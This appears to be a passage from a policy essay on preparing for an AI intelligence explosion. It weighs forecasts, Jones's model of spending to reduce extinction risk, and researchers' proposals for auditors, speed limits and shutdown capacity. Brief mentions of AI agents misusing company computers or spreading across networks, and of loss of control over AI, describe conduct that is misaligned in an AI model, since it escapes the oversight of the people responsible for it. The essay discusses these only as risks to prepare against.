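William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote Forethought's paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, apply the same test to a long list of problems. They reject the view that people need only make superintelligence safe and can then ask it to solve everything else. Some work really can wait, they say. AI may soon make today's manual search for new drugs look negligible, and nanotechnology will probably come too late in the process to need much attention now. Other problems can't wait, for several reasons:

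- Some arise before AI can help with them. A small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country or an AI company, and a later superintelligence would then be under that group's control.
- Some opportunities close early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had lasted nearly sixty years.
- Some human steps are slow whatever AI can do. Treaties take years to negotiate, and elected leaders usually stay in office for years.
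- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but a government that has already won has no reason to share.
- Somebody has to make sure that the right people can use the help. Civil servants in Britain and America who do sensitive work can't easily use the best models that the public already has.

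The argument is most convincing about slow institutions, where the obstacle is human and already visible. It is weaker about the details of distant problems, such as the legal rights of digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly recommend research on these problems, and it would be hard to justify much more.

Making AI safe is the riskiest problem for people to hand over to AI. Some researchers hope that AI will do this research for them. Conitzer replies that if AI does all of it, building that AI will be the last safety work humans do, and they will have to get it right by themselves.

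### How much to spend

The economist Charles Jones, whose model of research lies behind the growth equation, has tried to calculate a figure. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of an average life when they write safety rules. On that basis, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person, about $85,000. His main case makes four assumptions:

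1. AI brings a single 1% risk of extinction, ten years from now.
2. Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
3. Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
4. People value their own lives and give no weight to future generations.

His model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change to the main case | Recommended share of GDP each year |
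|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, he points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% from Covid-19.

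These recommendations look much too high given the model's assumptions, at least in the draft of March 2025. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000 (0.33% of $10 million). The model seems to measure the benefit in years of income and the cost in decades of income. If both are in years, even the first dollar spent in the main case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the right amount to spend is zero.

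At a higher risk of 5%, one of the median answers from AI researchers that Jones cites, the first dollar buys about two dollars' worth of safety. The answer also depends heavily on the third assumption, which is a guess. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying he can't name the exact figure.

The calculation is more useful for small programmes. A programme that cost 0.1% of GDP for one year would cost $85 per person. If it removed a thousandth of a 1% risk, that would be worth $100 per person. Even a very small reduction in risk would therefore justify the cost, though someone still has to show that a particular programme would achieve it.

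### What researchers and companies' own scientists propose

The most prominent proposals come from GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper that more than twenty researchers published on 28 September 2026. The researchers include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion* (2026).

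Their argument is mainly about the number of workers. Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more, much as in Ord's labour explosion. Stan reports that some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long research projects at mid-2028. Olson (2026) adds, in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, that they consider an explosion far from certain. The obstacles they list are largely those sceptics have raised. But "the window for action may close" if an explosion starts.

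They ask policymakers for three things:

1. Visibility. Auditors would work inside the leading companies, which would also have to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their systems improve.
2. Ways to steer and constrain an explosion. These include safety requirements for continuing development, a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, the means to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements with tools to verify them.
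3. Preparation of society, with emergency plans for large cyberattacks, outbreaks of disease, mass job losses and loss of control over AI.

Visibility has the best support because it requires fairly few resources and would reduce the uncertainty that makes everything else hard to judge. A speed limit has the weakest support because there is no agreed way to measure the speed. METR had to rely on Anthropic's own index, and its estimate had a wide margin of error.

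Pachocki and Clark recommend auditors for their own employers, which makes them more credible than executives who ask only for trust. But large companies can afford to comply with rules that might ruin smaller rivals, so the proposal isn't entirely against their interests.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and IFP, a think tank, both support some preparation despite uncertainty about how much AI progress will accelerate. CSET's report on its July 2025 expert workshop acknowledges that experts disagree on how likely a dramatic acceleration is, but holds that the possibility "warrants preparatory action now". IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* assesses a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated research. It finds good evidence of rapid progress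 towards full automation, but much less evidence about how far automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be.

Companies can act before any law requires it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems, even after automating those processes, and be able to detect AI agents misusing the company's computers.

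MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, because if progress comes in modest steps, no single step may seem like the moment to act. Their example is AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. In August 2026, AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only light supervision, up from 1% in March. The two measures aren't the same, but anyone who wants to set such a threshold should do it soon.

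### Plans for the wrong technology

Plans made early may be designed for a kind of machine that nobody builds. Chalmers and Bostrom both took brain emulation seriously as a route to superintelligence, but the advances of the 2020s came from training language models. A detailed safety code for emulated brains written in 2010 would be useless now. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of progress compressed into the decade after 1925, and they concede that even people who tried hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the changes.

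This objection lowers the value of early work without removing it. If only one plan in five turns out to fit, the illustrative limit of $20 billion falls to $4 billion. The objection applies mostly to plans that depend on a machine's design. An inspector who knows how to read a company's computing records will be useful whatever algorithm the company runs. Conditional commitments also lose little value by being made early. If a company promises to add particular safeguards once a test shows that its AI can help make biological weapons, it pays for little more than the test until then.

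### What restrictions cost

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to six million more deaths. But if the delay also lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points, it would on average prevent more deaths than it caused, even counting only people alive today. Nobody knows whether a year's delay would lower the risk that much, or whether AI would prevent so many deaths, so this calculation can't justify a ban or rule one out.

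Slides by Jones (2025) show that the acceptable risk from AI depends heavily on what AI offers. He imagines AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. If every doubling of income is worth the same to people, they should accept a risk as high as 33%. If each doubling is worth less than the last, which is more realistic, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or lower. But if AI also halves death rates, even these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%, because many of them would otherwise die of cancer or heart disease. So the prospect of cures can make a ban look wrong even if it would look obviously right for AI that offered only more consumer goods.

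A restriction can also do harm even if it fails. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if one country limits its developers and others don't, the least careful developers may take the lead. Developing ways to verify an agreement avoids most of these problems because it delays nobody's research. It would also make a later restriction more likely to work.

### Whether anything can be done

Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, has a more basic objection. In November 2026 he argued that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen, and people can do very little about it. Halving the pace of AI progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith thinks frightened governments might manage a slowdown but never a halt. He quotes Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because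 any country that forbids such machines merely ensures that someone else gets them first. Smith also expects safety research to fall behind immediately once progress explodes.

Two to five extra years, which Smith treats as minor, could be decisive for preparation. If training inspectors and negotiating a treaty takes eight years from now, both would be done before an intelligence explosion in 2037 but not before one in 2032.

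He also assumes that slowing down only moves the starting date. In the growth equation, a slowdown that halves *k* throughout also doubles the length of the explosion, so people would have twice as long to notice and respond. This doesn't help if the explosion takes only days, as in Vinge's fiction, but the time needed to train models and make chips is a good reason to doubt that it would be so fast.

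People can sometimes reduce the harm from an event they cannot prevent. Nobody can stop earthquakes, for example, but building codes can reduce the number of deaths. In his 1993 essay, Vinge thought people could not stop the singularity but could choose the conditions in which it began, and that some of these would be less harmful than others.

Smith is more convincing about plans that rely on human researchers keeping up once an explosion has started. Such plans would probably fail, which makes work done beforehand more valuable. He also doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than the rapid progress already happening, because he expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years at the current pace. If he is right about that, the case for preparation doesn't depend on an explosion.

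### Measures that help either way

Preparation is easiest to defend when it would be worthwhile even if AI improved slowly. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow progress, favour making society more resilient.

| Measure | If AI improves gradually | If an explosion comes |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger security for computer networks and AI companies | Fewer ordinary break-ins and thefts | AI agents find it harder to spread, and thieves to steal advanced models |
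| Public figures on how much AI research AI does | Better forecasts of jobs and growth | Earlier warning |
| Faster detection of new diseases | Fewer deaths in natural outbreaks | Some protection against engineered ones |
| Officials who can use the best models and also work without them | Better services and fewer failures | Governments can follow events and overrule bad advice |
| A rehearsed way to shut down a training run | Quicker response to ordinary faults | A chance to gain time |

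All of these measures cost money, and one that helps whether or not the scenario happens may still not be worth funding. Their advantage is that people who find the scenario plausible and people who don't can judge them by the same ordinary standards, since the scenario is only an extra reason to spend more.

Other preparations, such as an agreement between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligence, make sense only if an intelligence explosion is a real possibility. These measures have to pass the expected-value test on their own, and those that impose little burden and can be reversed should come first. Developing ways for each country to check how the other uses its largest data centres would take years and restrict nobody, so engineers could start now. Justifying a treaty that halts research would take much stronger evidence than anyone has yet.
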